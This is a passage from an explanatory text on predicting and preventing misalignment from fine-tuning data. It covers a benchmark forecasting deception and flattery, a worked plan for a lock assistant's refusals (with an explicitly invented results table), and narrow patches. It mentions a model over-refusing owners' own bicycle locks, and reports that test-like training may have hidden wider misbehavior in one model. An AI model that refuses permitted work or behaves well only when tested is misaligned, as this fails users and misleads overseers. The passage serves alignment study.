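### Forecasting problems from the data

Predicting that a dataset will cause trouble would cost less than finding out by training on it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is possible, using a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions. Each question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure, such as deception or flattery. The forecaster estimates the probability that training will increase the failure by more than harmless fine-tuning does. The researchers found the correct answers by training the models and giving them multiple-choice tests.

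Their best forecaster combines four numbers:

probability = σ(w₀ + w₁ × past rate + w₂ × coherence + w₃ × breadth + w₄ × starting rate)

The past rate is how often that failure appeared after earlier fine-tuning runs. To measure coherence, an AI agent reads the dataset and writes a report, and a language model then rates how consistently the data push toward the failure. Breadth is the highest coherence rating among the 16 failures. The starting rate is how often the model picks the bad answer before fine-tuning. The weights w₀ to w₄ come from runs with weaker models and different datasets.

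Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it didn't, this forecaster ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading language models that only read the question and a sample of the data scored between 48% and 65%. The forecaster's learned formula relies much more on breadth than on the rating for the specific failure, which fits the idea that narrow data can strengthen a broad persona.

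An accuracy of about 70% on a balanced test still means many false alarms, because only about 22% of the test cases were real failures. If the forecaster is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, about 40% of its warnings would be correct, and about one in nine of its all-clears would be wrong. That is good enough to decide which datasets need a trial run first, but it can't replace the trial.

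Using the forecasts to remove suspicious examples had mixed results. On the multiple-choice tests, filtering an ordinary chat dataset gave the smallest increase in misalignment, or tied for the smallest, for each of the four models. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the misalignment score rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, but the error bars overlapped.

The datasets that Chen and colleagues built to cause failures all contain bad answers. The old bird names and the breeding advice contained no bad answers, so nobody knows whether the forecaster would have flagged them. The forecaster also predicts only increases in bad behavior, so the lock assistant's developer can't use it to find out that adding recipes will weaken the refusals.

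### A worked plan for the lock assistant

The developer first writes down decisions on the questions the original rule left open. Doing this before training keeps the finished model's answers from influencing what counts as correct.

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| The user's own filing cabinet has jammed | Help |
| A toddler has locked the bathroom door | Help |
| A student wants to practice on a padlock they bought | Help |
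| A colleague is away and the user needs a file from the colleague's locked desk | Refuse, and suggest contacting the colleague |
| A landlord wants to get into a tenant's flat | Refuse to help with the lock, but explain the rules on giving notice |

The target data consist of 500 forbidden and 500 permitted lock requests in plain chats. Every run trains the model on each request four times, so exposure to the target never changes. The reference run uses no other data. One variant spreads the same requests over ten contexts, such as files and long conversations. Three other variants each add 1,000 examples of one kind, also seen four times: general requests answered by the original model, conversations about respecting other people's property, or detailed borderline cases.

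The runs with added data are twice as long as the reference run, so the developer continues the reference run to the same length and tests it at both lengths. If the extra training on the target makes little difference, length probably doesn't explain the other results. The factorial design described earlier could separate variety from quantity more thoroughly, but only the most promising variants would justify the extra runs.

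A single score can combine refusals and over-refusals, as in *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026):

score = forbidden requests refused − γ × permitted requests refused

With γ = 1, a model that refuses everything scores zero. The paper recommends reporting both rates alongside the score, because different mistakes can produce the same score. A company that sells locks might choose a larger γ, since its customers would ask many permitted questions.

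The developer calculates this score for requests like those in training and for contexts that appear in none of the runs. These new contexts include harmless requests that only resemble forbidden ones, such as asking how to unlock one's own phone.

Finally, each model gets the same later training on 2,000 unrelated examples and repeats the first test. The earlier scores can't replace this step. In experiments with small models, *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that performance right after training did not predict how much early exposure to the data would help later. It also found that the ranking of methods appeared very early in the later training and then stayed the same, so a short run may be enough to compare the variants.

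Before looking at any results, the developer sets minimum scores of 85 on the specified cases, 75 in new contexts and 60 after later training. The results below are invented averages over three seeds.

| Training data | Forbidden refused | Permitted refused | Score | Score in new contexts | Score after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 97% | 9% | 88 | 52 | 41 |
| Target alone, twice as long | 98% | 11% | 87 | 50 | 44 |
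| Target in ten contexts | 94% | 8% | 86 | 77 | 56 |
| Target and general requests | 95% | 5% | 90 | 43 | 64 |
| Target and property conversations | 94% | 5% | 89 | 69 | 62 |
| Target and border cases | 98% | 3% | 95 | 60 | 39 |

The border cases give the best score on the specification but the worst score after later training. General requests make the behavior last longer but lower the score in new contexts by nine points, which may be because the behavior becomes confined to plain chats. The ten contexts improve the score in new contexts the most but fall just short on persistence.

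No variant meets all three minimums, so the developer tries combining the target in ten contexts with general requests spread over the same ten contexts. The context then no longer predicts whether to refuse. The developer has to test this combination directly because the separate gains may not add up. For example, when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado combined their two kinds of rehearsal, the effects did not simply add together.

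Suppose the combined model scores 89 on the specified cases, 79 in new contexts and 70 after later training. It meets every minimum, so the developer checks it on fresh test requests and then chooses it. The check is needed because picking the best of several models on one test favors a model that was lucky on that test.

The specification covers only locks and asks for ordinary answers to everything else. The property conversations fit it less well, though they came close and might seem the more principled choice. A model that also refused to discuss a borrowed ladder would have learned a broader value than the developer asked for. If the developer wants that broader value, the specification should include it, and the tests should cover ladders too.

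### When a narrow patch is enough

After release, users report that the assistant refuses to help them remove their own bicycle locks. The developer finds that every bicycle in the training data was stolen. Adding 50 examples of owners with their own bicycles is a sensible fix, because the cause is known and the affected requests are easy to list. In the context-confusion experiments, 50 examples about privacy were enough to correct the privacy models. Azarbal and colleagues found weak transfer between subjects, which is useful here because a patch about bicycles is unlikely to change much else.

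Someone might instead report that the assistant explained how to open a stranger's shed when the request was inside a spreadsheet. Training on fifty refusals in spreadsheets would probably fix that case. But if the assistant also fails in emails and code comments, the fault is that it learned to refuse only in chats, and the patch would hide the only symptom anyone had noticed while leaving the fault in place. Training on test-like scenarios may have hidden wider misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same way.

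The developer can tell these cases apart by looking for related failures before applying the patch. If requests in emails and code comments get the right answers, a spreadsheet patch is probably enough. If they fail too, the developer can train on examples from spreadsheets and emails and keep the code comments for testing. Better results on the code comments would show that the fix extends beyond the contexts used in training. If the code comments still fail, adding them to the training data would make the test pass but leave no evidence that the fix works in other contexts.

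A patch for broad misbehavior also needs to be tested under later training. Huang and colleagues found that after benign training had made the model behave well again, a few steps of harmful fine-tuning could fully restore emergent misalignment. For the bicycle fault, a more relevant check is to fine-tune the model briefly on ordinary requests, then ask it the same questions from owners who have lost their keys.
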